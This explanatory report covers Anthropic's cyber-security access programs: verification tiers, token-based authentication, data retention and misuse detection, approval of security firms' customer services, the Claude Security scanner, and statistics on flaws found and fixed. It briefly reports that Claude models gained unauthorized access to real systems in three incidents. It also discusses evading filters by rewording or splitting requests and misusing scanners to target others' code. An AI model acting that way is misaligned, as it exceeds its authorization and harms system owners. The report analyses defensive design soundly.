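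The instructions for the two higher tiers contradict each other. On Anthropic's application checklist, organizations attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but according to the Console setup steps, both tiers "need API keys turned off". The checklist may be out of date, or it may refer to keys the organization uses elsewhere. A red team should follow the Console rule, because a workspace stays inactive until it meets Console's requirements.

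### How Workload Identity Federation replaces a key

Anthropic recommends that teams move to Workload Identity Federation, in which a system the organization already uses confirms the identity of the organization's software. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* gives the details.

Suppose the hospital's overnight script runs in Amazon's cloud. An administrator first names Amazon as an identity provider that Anthropic should trust for this hospital. She then creates a service account, which is an identity for software instead of a person, and writes a rule that lets this particular script act as that account. From then on, the login works like this:

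1. Amazon's cloud gives the script an identity token, a short signed statement of which script it is.
2. The script sends this token to Anthropic and specifies the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against Amazon's public keys and compares the details with the rule.
4. If everything matches, Anthropic sends back an access token that soon expires.
5. The script includes the access token with each request and repeats the exchange shortly before it runs out.

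An access token lasts an hour by default. Administrators can choose anything from one minute to 24 hours, and Anthropic suggests ten minutes in its setup wizard. At the default, someone who steals a token at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average, instead of three and a half days. According to Anthropic's *Federation Rules*, each token also works in only one workspace, so one stolen from the hospital's incident responders would not work in its red team's workspace.

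Workload identity federation also helps after a theft. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* explains that each piece of software can have its own identity and audit trail, whereas scripts that share a key are hard to tell apart.

An intruder can still request new tokens for as long as he controls the computer that runs the script. Anthropic acknowledges that the method is only as secure as the identity provider behind it. If an old API key is still in the script's settings, Anthropic's software uses that key instead of the new method. Administrators therefore need to remove the key everywhere it is set and then delete it.

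### Who gets access inside an organization

To assign access in Console, an administrator picks a non-default workspace, adds the people who need access and turns on the tier. In Claude Enterprise, the administrator attaches the tier to a new or existing custom role. Employees with a built-in role do not get access, even if they belong to the approved team.

An organization with more than one tier should keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account. For example, a hospital's incident responders would work under Defense Access, while its red team would use a separate workspace with looser safeguards. If someone stole an incident responder's login, Claude would still block most attacks attempted with it.

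Console shows how many seats an organization has used at the two higher tiers. Administrators take up seats, so an organization with ten administrators who do no testing has only 15 of its 25 Specialized Access seats left for testers. Anthropic says the suspension for going over the limit applies to "every workspace", which taken literally includes workspaces with Defense Access. Adding one red teamer too many could therefore interrupt the people responding to an attack, which is a good reason to check the count before adding anyone.

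### Data retention and human review

Members must let Anthropic store data, but the program's help page doesn't say for how long. The standard workspace setting is 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required the same period for Mythos-class models since June 9, 2026, whether or not the customer is in the program.

The company's main argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, someone may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A filter that checks each version separately and keeps no record can't detect the pattern. Stored data can also show unusual account activity, such as when a tester who normally works in Ohio starts writing exploits at 4 a.m. from another country.

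Misuse can also be unintentional, because an AI agent can go beyond its instructions. Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. During an authorized test, an agent could similarly attack a system outside the agreed scope.

By default, no one at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. When an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as of December 4, it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero data retention contract.

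Anthropic calls these exceptions rare, but they may be much more common for a red team, whose ordinary work consists of activity that the automated systems are built to detect.

Customers already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the program with zero data retention, as long as the work is internal.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Many banks, hospitals and law firms can't easily let another company store their conversations. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced on September 1, is meant to solve this by keeping prompts and outputs in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's own encryption keys. Automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

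Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* on November 24 that the system had launched as a public beta. A day later, Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that it worked on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, submitting its request form doesn't guarantee access.

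On December 2, the Cyber Verification Program's help page still described storage in the customer's own cloud as coming once the system was generally available. Ordinary retention therefore probably still applies to members without an exemption.

Each warning comes as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's staff have to find the conversation in their own storage. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, confirms that they handle the investigation internally. This should work well against someone who steals a tester's account, because the firm can ask the tester whether she was working at the time, but badly against a dishonest firm, which would receive the warning about its own attack. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a warning.

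OpenAI has a similar design. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), however, its system would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the conversation, so the company would at least know that something had happened. For a program built on vetting, that seems better than leaving the whole response to the customer.

### Amazon Bedrock

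Suppose the regional hospital already uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and its incident response team wants Defense Access. On Bedrock, Amazon handles the data, and stored conversations stay in Amazon's cloud. The program requires human review of automated flags by default, but Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't yet support it. For that reason, Bedrock customers, including the hospital, need an exemption from data retention.

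Oddly, a bank with an exemption can use the program on Bedrock even though no one stores its conversations, while a hospital willing to allow storage can't. Anthropic presumably accepts this because it has already decided it can do without human review for exempt customers.

The hospital could probably get access fastest through Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service where Anthropic handles the data itself and offers all three tiers. But the hospital would then have to accept Anthropic as another vendor that holds its data. Businesses told Anthropic that adding such a vendor takes a lot of work because they have to notify their customers and update contracts.

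Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should eventually solve the problem, because the customer's own staff would review the warnings. Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the services in the beta and reports that Amazon runs the safeguards there. A week later, the program's help page still included instructions for Bedrock customers to wait until the system became available. A hospital that gets into the beta should ask its Anthropic account team whether beta access is enough.

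### Attestations without audits

Anthropic's help page mentions no inspection or audit of the controls that organizations attest to. A firm eager for access could describe controls it only plans to add as if they were already in place.

Cyber insurers have also had problems with applicants' statements about their own security. In 2022, Travelers sued International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had attested to using multi-factor authentication when it applied for insurance. Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect its firewall, and said it learned this after a ransomware attack. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Anthropic has less recourse than an insurer, which can refuse to pay a claim, because it can't take back an exploit that someone has already written with a stolen account.

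But Anthropic has more than the customer's word for some controls. Console won't activate a workspace that fails its requirements, including the one on API keys. Many in-house red teams also submit an outside auditor's report on their company's security with their applications. The objection is strongest for controls that Anthropic can't easily check, such as background checks, and for testing firms that qualify with a single CVE credit and send no evidence about their own security.

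A full audit of every applicant would shut out many small firms and make a two-day decision on Defense Access impossible. Spot checks on some Red Team members would cost much less and give every firm a reason to attest honestly.

### Records of unpatched flaws

Storing approved users' conversations also creates a target for intruders, because these users tell Claude about unfixed flaws in hospital portals, online shops and possibly power grids. An intruder who reached the stored conversations could find working exploits against many organizations at once. A court could also order Anthropic to hand over records, which might worry a foreign bank more than a break-in would.

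Automatic deletion limits how much data builds up. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so a record deleted after 30 days will often be gone while the flaw is still open. Deletion helps less with flagged conversations, which probably contain the most dangerous exploits and which Anthropic may keep for two years.

Deleting all records immediately would make a stolen account much harder to notice, and Axios reports that OpenAI also says it needs some context over time to detect risks. It is better to spread the records out, as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does by leaving each customer's conversations in the customer's own cloud. A break-in at Anthropic would then expose far less, but each customer would have to secure its own records. An intruder already inside a hospital's network might find a list of the hospital's security weaknesses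 in them.

Anthropic's zero data retention contracts don't cover the individual Pro, Max and Ultra plans, and it offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards only to organizations. A bug bounty hunter testing an online shop can leave the shop's name out of her prompts, but that becomes difficult once she wants Claude to look at the site itself.

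## Security firms that use Claude for their customers

A testing firm with Red Team Access needs a second approval before using that access on its clients' systems. It can apply for this approval only after joining the program.

### Internal and external use

As of December 2, 2026, Anthropic defines internal use as security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty research. External use is security work for customers, or in a product that customers use. Every tier covers internal use, but external use needs a separate approval for each service or product.

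Anthropic doesn't explain this split on its help page, but the likely reason is that it has vetted the firm and knows nothing about its customers. If the firm let customers type requests into its version of Claude, Claude would block fewer of their requests even though they hadn't shown a passport or a certificate, and one of them might be a ransomware gang. The risk also depends on what the firm sells. A firm that writes test reports for hospitals could later launch an app that scans any website a visitor names, so it makes sense to review each offering separately.

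The original program had no such procedure. In July, companies that had built products on Claude could only fill in Anthropic's interest form to find out whether they were eligible. Some firms that serve customers joined anyway. Mondoo, which finds and fixes vulnerabilities for its customers, announced its acceptance and called it "a useful signal" for people comparing security vendors. Membership alone no longer covers the services such vendors sell, so buyers now have reason to ask whether Anthropic has approved the particular service they are paying for.

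A single company can do security work both for itself and for customers. SecurityBrief quoted Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode as saying that access through the original program would let its teams reason about attack paths as an adversary would. Under the current rules, this counts as internal use if staff do it to secure ArmorCode's own software, but ArmorCode would need the second approval to do it on a customer's systems.

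### Three kinds of customer work

In a managed service, only the firm's staff use Claude. They review the work, and the customer receives only the finished version. The firm with four testers would fit this category. If a hospital hired it to test the patient portal, the testers would use Claude to find and confirm flaws, then give the hospital a report.

A constrained product is software that customers use themselves but that doesn't let them direct the model or see its raw output. For example, a vendor could sell a tool that collects suspicious files from a hospital's computers, has Claude analyze them and shows the hospital's staff an alert with a severity rating. The vendor doesn't have to check each alert, but the hospital can't use the tool for anything else.

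Any other customer-facing product is unconstrained. For example, a chat assistant might let the hospital's analyst paste in a malicious program and ask questions about it. That could be very useful during an attack because the analyst can keep asking until she understands the program, but a criminal could do the same. Anthropic's October definition of unconstrained products also covered those that show Claude's responses as written, even if customers can't prompt the model.

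| Type of work | October 24, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Open | Open |
| Constrained product | Closed, but firms could express interest | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Closed, but firms could express interest | Closed |

A vendor still can't get approval for a product that carries out penetration tests automatically, since that is offensive work. It could instead have its own staff run the tool and sell the results as a managed service. Those staff would presumably count toward the usual limit of 75 users, so a consultancy with more testers than that couldn't have them all use the tool for client work.

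As of December 2, the data retention exemption that firms on Amazon Bedrock need for the program covers only internal use, so a firm that uses Claude only through Bedrock apparently can't use the program for its customers yet.

### Applying for approval

An administrator of the approved account registers each offering in the Verification Portal. For a managed service, Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. For a constrained product, it asks for a link to the product and a description of what it does, who uses it and how they interact with it. Both applications require a security contact and the name and title of a company officer who signs off. The sign-off makes it harder for management to claim later that it didn't know what the firm was selling.

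The applicant also accepts an extra contract, the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. In October, managed service applicants also had to confirm six security commitments, which Anthropic didn't list on the help page. In its December instructions, Anthropic only asks applicants to "confirm the terms". A firm can't edit or withdraw its application after submitting it.

Anthropic aims to decide in about one week. For the firm with four testers, that week is in addition to the wait of at least two weeks for Red Team Access. The firm might save time by applying as soon as it has Defense Access, because approval for any tier is enough to register a service. But Anthropic doesn't say whether a service approved at that stage could include exploit writing once the firm has Red Team Access.

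A firm that serves customers without explicit approval violates the program's terms. Anthropic can remove it from the program, which would also end the firm's internal access. On the October page, Anthropic told firms to wait for approval but didn't mention removal.

In the meantime, firms can use ordinary Claude for clients. In Console, they can keep client work in a separate workspace where the program is turned off and the ordinary blocks apply.

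### The argument from limited outputs

The three categories appear to follow from Anthropic's argument of August 21, 2026, that direct access to a model is much riskier than a fixed output such as a patch. If a request fails, a user with direct access can reword it or split it into innocent-looking pieces.

A security firm's product can run Claude in the background for one defined task and return only what the product was built to provide. Anthropic's example is a tool that fixes vulnerabilities. Its users get a list of suggested patches but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic said that it and its partners also had measures to check that the model stays within its intended scope.

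This fits the order in which Anthropic has opened applications. A managed service has people between the customer and the model who may notice an odd request. A constrained product relies on its design instead, and Anthropic has so far approved such products only for defensive work. With a chat assistant, the customer talks to the model directly, so the argument is no reassurance.

Anthropic was working with security vendors to build Mythos 5 into their tools well before it opened applications for constrained products. It also picks partners for other work. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) lists CrowdStrike and Dragos among the members of Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. A smaller vendor without such a relationship had to wait for applications to open.

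### Claude Security

Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, is the best example of a product with limited outputs. It has used Mythos models since August 21. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security* page as of November 24, it is in public beta for Enterprise plan customers, who don't need to join the Cyber Verification Program. KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that thousands of organizations have found more than a million vulnerabilities since April.

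Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes how the product worked in late October. A customer connects up to eight code repositories. Claude reads the code, writes a threat model and runs a thorough first scan, which can take hours. It critically reviews its findings before showing them. After the first scan, it scans changes as programmers make them. Each finding includes the flaw's location and severity, how an attacker would exploit it and how to fix it.

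A customer who clicks "Fix" moves to Claude Code, which uses the models the organization already has. The chat attached to each project also runs on one of those models. So although Mythos finds the flaw, if a customer outside the program then asks for an exploit, the request goes to an ordinary model and the usual blocks apply.

Customers have some influence over the scan because they can edit the threat model and add documents that affect what Claude flags. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would treat the same features in another vendor's product as harmless configuration or as customers giving the model their own instructions, which would make the product unconstrained. Anthropic competes with the vendors it judges, so it should publish a clearer definition of a constrained product. It had also been selling Mythos scans for two months by October 24, when other vendors could still only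 express interest in offering a constrained product.

### What a vulnerability report gives an attacker

A scanner is harder to misuse than a chat window because its outputs are limited. A thief can't make Claude Security write ransomware or plan a break-in, but may not need to, because some flaws are easy to exploit once described. Anthropic gives an example of a finding in which a web address contains an order number, and changing the number shows a stranger's order. Anyone who reads that finding can carry out the attack with a browser.

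Other flaws take more work to exploit. With a report of a memory error, for instance, an attacker may still need days of difficult programming to take over a machine. A different model may be able to help him, though, since even the small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code in Anthropic's June tests. An attacker can also learn what was wrong by comparing the code before and after a patch.

Anthropic itself treated findings as sensitive under Glasswing's original secrecy rule. It loosened this in May under pressure from people who thought the rule put smaller organizations at a disadvantage. Quartz (2026) reported that one of them, US Representative Josh Gottheimer, had written to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. He was right that other users of the same software need to know, but a warning that tells them about a weakness can also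 reveal it to attackers.

Whether a report does good or harm therefore depends largely on who receives it. The owner of the code can fix the flaw, while a thief can only exploit it or sell it. Anthropic's rules for Claude Security reflect this. Customers may scan only code that they or their company own and have the rights to scan, and they may not scan code licensed from someone else. A hospital that bought its patient portal from a software company would have to ask that company to run the scan. For the same reason, a testing firm can't use Claude Security on a client's code, even with permission. (A separate plugin for Claude Code does allow this. Anthropic tells its users to scan only code that they own or have permission to test, but the plugin uses only the models available in the user's account.)

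The rule is harder to enforce. For code on GitHub, an owner has to install Anthropic's app and choose which repositories it can read, and Claude Security checks that each user belongs to the right GitHub organization. For code stored elsewhere, the customer supplies the repository's address and an access token. These checks show that the customer controls the repository, but a thief who stole a hospital's source code could put it in his own repository and pass them. He would need a paid Enterprise account, which would leave records that could help identify him.

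Open-source code is even harder to protect because anyone can download it. The rule bans scanning outside open-source projects but seems to allow scanning open-source code within a company's own software, which most companies' software includes. An attacker could copy a popular library into a private project and scan it there. Anthropic also offers maintainers free scans of their projects, and Johnson reports that the results include a proof of concept showing that the flaw is real. It is very important that these results go only to the maintainers.

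Managed services have a similar weakness. A criminal could hire an honest testing firm, claim to own a competitor's website and receive a professional report on how to break into it. In October, Anthropic specified that a managed service works on systems the customer owns or operates. The December definition omits this, although the Usage Policy still applies. The listed application materials don't include an explanation of how the firm checks who owns a system.

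Anthropic could easily add that question to the form. For websites, a firm can ask the customer to add a code to the domain's settings, which only someone who controls the domain can do. A firm that receives source code has no equally simple test, but before starting work it can ask for a contract that shows who wrote the code and compare the code with public projects.

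## The Anthropic Cyber Mission and its relation to the program

AI models now find software flaws much faster than people can fix them. Anthropic launched its Cyber Mission on October 8, 2026, two days after it expanded the Cyber Verification Program (CVP). In the announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough, even though Project Glasswing's members had found many vulnerabilities.

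### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Reuters in Claims Journal. Anthropic had found 5,500 more by October in its own scans of open-source code. So far, more than 33,000 of the flaws have been rated critical or high severity.

The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some partners, so Anthropic calls it an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. If "impact" means the number of flaws, the total would be at least 645,000. The other partners surely found something, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the fivefold estimate. It may be too high if the partners with the most to report were also the most willing to take part in the survey.

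It is also unclear how many of these flaws remain open. Todd reports that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many they had patched.

Public evidence is better for open-source software, because Anthropic keeps a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report to maintainers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, took the September count of 202 fixed flaws from this ledger.

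Those 202 fixes are 0.8% of all 26,153 findings but 7.4% of the 2,736 on the ledger at the time. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the larger total counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before anyone checks it. The 0.8% shows how far the whole effort has progressed, but it is a poor measure of how well maintainers are coping, since Anthropic hadn't told them about most of the findings. The 7.4% is a fairer measure, though it slightly understates their progress because the ledger included 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn and 191 that it apparently hadn't reported yet.

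Neither percentage applies to the partners' 129,000 flaws, because the ledger covers open-source code that Anthropic scanned, while many partners scanned their own systems. The partners may well have fixed a larger share, since a bank can order its engineers to fix its code, but a volunteer maintainer may have to do the work in their spare time.

Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, has a commercial interest in this subject. But Anthropic's own figures lead to much the same conclusion. Its dashboard, which summarizes the same work as the ledger, gave 421 patched flaws at the time of Garrity's count, and Garrity couldn't reconcile this with the ledger's 202. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on November 2:

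| | Garrity's count, September 2026 | Dashboard, November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries on the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 1.6% | 1.7% |

By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched about one in eight. They had patched about 200 more than at the earlier dashboard count, which probably dates from August 26, but the number of candidate flaws Claude had found grew by almost as large a percentage. At that pace, maintainers would need about four years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. This estimate is crude because many of the reports are recent and patches take time to write.

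Anthropic has its own backlog of candidate vulnerabilities awaiting review. Six outside security firms reproduce each candidate they receive, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates at the Mission's launch, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By November 2 there were almost 9,000 more candidates, but the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 in total and confirmed 94% of those as real.

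### How much the unfixed flaws matter

Attackers have exploited very few of these flaws so far. Garrity found two exploited flaws among 300. According to Todd, they were in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program. For AI-assisted discoveries in general, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that 14 of 1,061 were exploited, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for all vulnerabilities.

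Most of the backlog will therefore probably never hurt anyone, but defenders don't know in advance which flaws attackers will choose. The figures also include only attacks that somebody noticed, and the rate could rise as criminals get better AI tools. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, notes in Todd's article that a flaw in an exposed critical system is very different from one behind effective isolation. Only someone who knows the network can tell the two apart, and small utilities and volunteer projects are short of people with the time to do so.

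### The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

The first part of the Mission is the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. It concentrates on operational technology, the controllers and industrial networks that run equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) lists 11 founding partners: four consultancies (Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and Booz Allen Hamilton), five security companies (Dragos, CrowdStrike, Nozomi Networks, Insane Cyber and Palo Alto Networks) and two equipment makers (Rockwell Automation and Hitachi).

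Infrastructure operators already rely on these companies. Anthropic gives the companies its frontier models, on-site engineers and threat research to help them find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems. A town's water utility would therefore get help from a company that may already know its equipment, and Anthropic wouldn't have to deal with thousands of utilities itself.

The drawback is that the utility has to be a customer of one of the partners. Even then it may have to wait, because Anthropic said in the announcement quoted by Johnson that it would begin with a small group of providers to learn which strategies work. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic signs CrowdStrike, Hitachi and 9 more to defend power and water* that Hitachi will join the program's working groups and share its knowledge of operational technology. Anthropic hasn't published results from the program,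 so it's too early to judge whether the approach works.

Some utilities may get help through their state government instead. In June, Anthropic began a similar effort for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. By October, it said it had provided models and technical support to more than half the states.

### OSS Scanner

The Mission's second part, OSS Scanner, is a free service for open-source projects. It was partly a response to maintainers who had asked for everything Claude had found in their software, including findings no one had checked.

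A core maintainer applies by submitting a change to a public GitHub repository that adds the project to a list. If Anthropic accepts the project, the process goes like this:

1. The maintainer can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs might come from an attacker and how to rate severity.
2. Claude scans the code and sends a first set of reports by email.
3. Each report explains a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and sometimes suggests a patch.
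4. The maintainer decides which reports are right and what to fix first.
5. Later scans look for newly introduced flaws and for older ones that Claude missed.

No human reviews these reports before the maintainer gets them. This avoids the queue at the outside firms, but the maintainer has to do the checking the firms would have done.

How much work that is depends on how accurate the reports are. Before the launch, penetration testers examined 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner, covering 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). With a sample of this size, the true share of invalid reports could be as high as 5% or 6%, which is still low enough for a maintainer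 to take each report seriously.

Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library. Arapov said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found them especially useful when they came with a working exploit, because an engineer could verify the flaw immediately.

Not every project has had this experience. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the networking tool curl, where Mythos reported five findings: three false positives, one ordinary bug and one real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to say much about the model's overall accuracy, and Anthropic may have improved its methods since then, but the curl results show that a single project can get much worse results than average.

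Severity ratings are a bigger concern. Among ledger findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers may sometimes play down flaws in their own software, but they usually know better than Claude whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. A volunteer who believes every "critical" label could waste time on flaws that hardly matter. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic warns that the scanner can overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions. Constantin reports that Anthropic limits its liability for the service to $1,000, so a project harmed by a bad report could recover very little.

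Unreviewed reports have no mandatory publication deadline. If Anthropic later validates a finding through its ordinary process, a 90-day period may begin when it notifies the maintainers. Having no deadline is easier on volunteers, who can also pause the reports or leave the service. But it also puts less pressure on a project to act, so a serious flaw could stay open for a long time without users knowing.

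Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the scanner as a service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high or critical severity, so it isn't meant for the projects with the fewest resources. It also favors established software that many people depend on, and usually excludes new projects. Limiting the service to projects that keep up is sensible, since more reports would only add to the burden of a maintainer who can't deal with the ones she has. She has to look elsewhere for help, though she can still receive the smaller number of reports that people have reviewed.

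### The Defender Advantage Fund

Some of that help could come from a fund that Anthropic announced on August 21, before it launched the Mission. Anthropic said the $35 million fund would help secure open-source software. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, calls it the Defender Advantage Fund. The fund provides credits for using Claude, which developers can spend on fixing vulnerabilities and improving the security of critical infrastructure.

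Credits suit a maintainer who has time but can't afford a strong model, while one who needs to pay someone to review patches would be better off with cash. Giving $35 million in credits also costs Anthropic less than giving $35 million in cash, assuming it charges more for Claude than Claude costs to run.

### Permission and practical help

Anthropic uses the CVP to decide who may use Claude with fewer blocks on security work. The Mission provides models, staff and scans to defenders who are short of resources. Glasswing did some of both by giving its members a restricted model and usage credits. In October, Anthropic moved the members' access into the CVP and made the Mission its main effort to support defenders in other ways.

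Many defenders need both. A utility might have permission to use Mythos and no one with time to use it, while a security engineer with plenty of time might find that Claude refuses to analyze the malware in front of her. The two efforts would help a water utility and an open-source maintainer in different ways:

| | Cyber Verification Program | Cyber Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility | Its own staff can use Claude for defensive work under Defense Access | A partner company finds and fixes flaws in its systems, with support from Anthropic |
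| Open-source maintainer | She can direct Claude herself to confirm flaws in her project and test fixes | She receives scan reports without having to run a model |
| Main requirement | Identity checks, security controls and a paid account or cloud service | For the utility, a participating partner; for the maintainer, an established project that can handle more reports |
| Main limit | Someone has to have the time and skill to use the model | The utility or project has to fit Anthropic's plans |

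The Mission would probably be more valuable than Defense Access to the utility with one technician. Defense Access would help her if she found a strange program on the pump computer, provided she already knew how to investigate it. Through the Mission, an engineer from a partner company could look for weaknesses before an attack and help replace a faulty controller. But she can apply for Defense Access today, while she has to wait for a partner to offer the Mission's help.

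A maintainer may get more out of using OSS Scanner and the CVP together. Suppose OSS Scanner reports that a malformed image can crash her image-opening library and perhaps let an attacker take control. She has to check whether the report is true, and ordinary Claude may block her attempt. Defense Access eases those blocks. Anthropic no longer checks such reports before sending them, which gives maintainers who join OSS Scanner more reason to apply for the CVP too.

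She doesn't appear to need a CVP tier to join the scanner. Anthropic runs the model, she receives only the reports, and she signs up on GitHub instead of in the Verification Portal. Claude Security likewise gives its users Mythos's findings without letting them use Mythos directly.

### Whether the infrastructure partners need a tier

It is less clear whether the 11 founding partners need a CVP tier. Neither Sabin nor Johnson mentions one as a condition for joining the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, and neither describes an exemption from the CVP's rules.

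If the ordinary rules apply, a partner needs a tier that suits the work and separate approval for each service it provides to customers. A consultancy that analyzes malware for one customer and attacks a power grid's control system for another might therefore need different tiers for different teams.

Some partners probably already have an access tier. Hitachi joined Glasswing in June, according to Constantin, and Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access in October. Dragos had access to Mythos Preview in June, so it was presumably a member too. These partners would still need approval for customer work, because even Specialized Access covers only internal use until Anthropic approves a service.

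Anthropic may also have made separate agreements with the partners. Sabin reports that several were already using Claude on October 8 to fix vulnerabilities and help customers do the same. Anthropic had introduced the three tiers only two days earlier, which left little time for a new application and review. But the partners may have been using older approvals, or doing work such as patching that Claude allows without special approval. If Anthropic's on-site engineers operate the model themselves, a partner might not need approval for that part of the work.

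Anthropic should state the rule publicly, because it affects competitors and customers. A small security firm that protects water utilities must apply for a tier and then register its service. If Accenture or PwC can skip those steps, it gains an advantage unrelated to the quality of its work. A utility also has an interest in knowing whether the company that tests its pumps has passed the CVP's checks on staff and devices.

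### Paying for the work and installing the fixes

Sabin notes that Anthropic didn't say whether partners would get free access to the models or who would pay for the computing. This matters most to small utilities, because if partners have to pay full price, they will presumably pass the cost on to customers. A town that can't afford a security consultant today would then still be unable to afford one who uses Claude.

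Anthropic has been more specific about other offers. OSS Scanner is free for projects, and the Defender Advantage Fund has a stated size. In June, GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering usage credits to a group of up to 100 states and other government agencies. Anthropic could similarly set aside credits for the partners' smallest customers.

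Sabin also found it unclear how the partners would safely test and install fixes without disrupting utilities. An open-source maintainer can publish a patch in an afternoon and withdraw it if something breaks, but a water utility may have to stop a pump to update its controller, and a faulty update could prevent the pump from restarting. Constantin explains that operators often can't take such systems offline, so known flaws can remain unpatched for years.

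A careful utility would test the update on a spare controller, then install it when demand is low, with someone on site who can run the pumps by hand. Claude could help write the test plan, but the utility needs a spare controller, and many small utilities may not have one. On-site engineers from Anthropic would be useful here if they work alongside people who know the plant, since experience with AI models doesn't teach anyone how a town's water system behaves when a valve closes too quickly.

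Some controllers will never get a patch, because their manufacturer no longer supports them or has gone out of business. The utility can put these controllers on a separate network that office computers and the internet can't reach, and replace them when there is money. Anthropic seems to have had this kind of problem in mind when it wrote that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". A partner could help a lot just by using Claude to find which of a utility's old controllers an attacker can reach from outside, so that the technician knows which ones to disconnect first.
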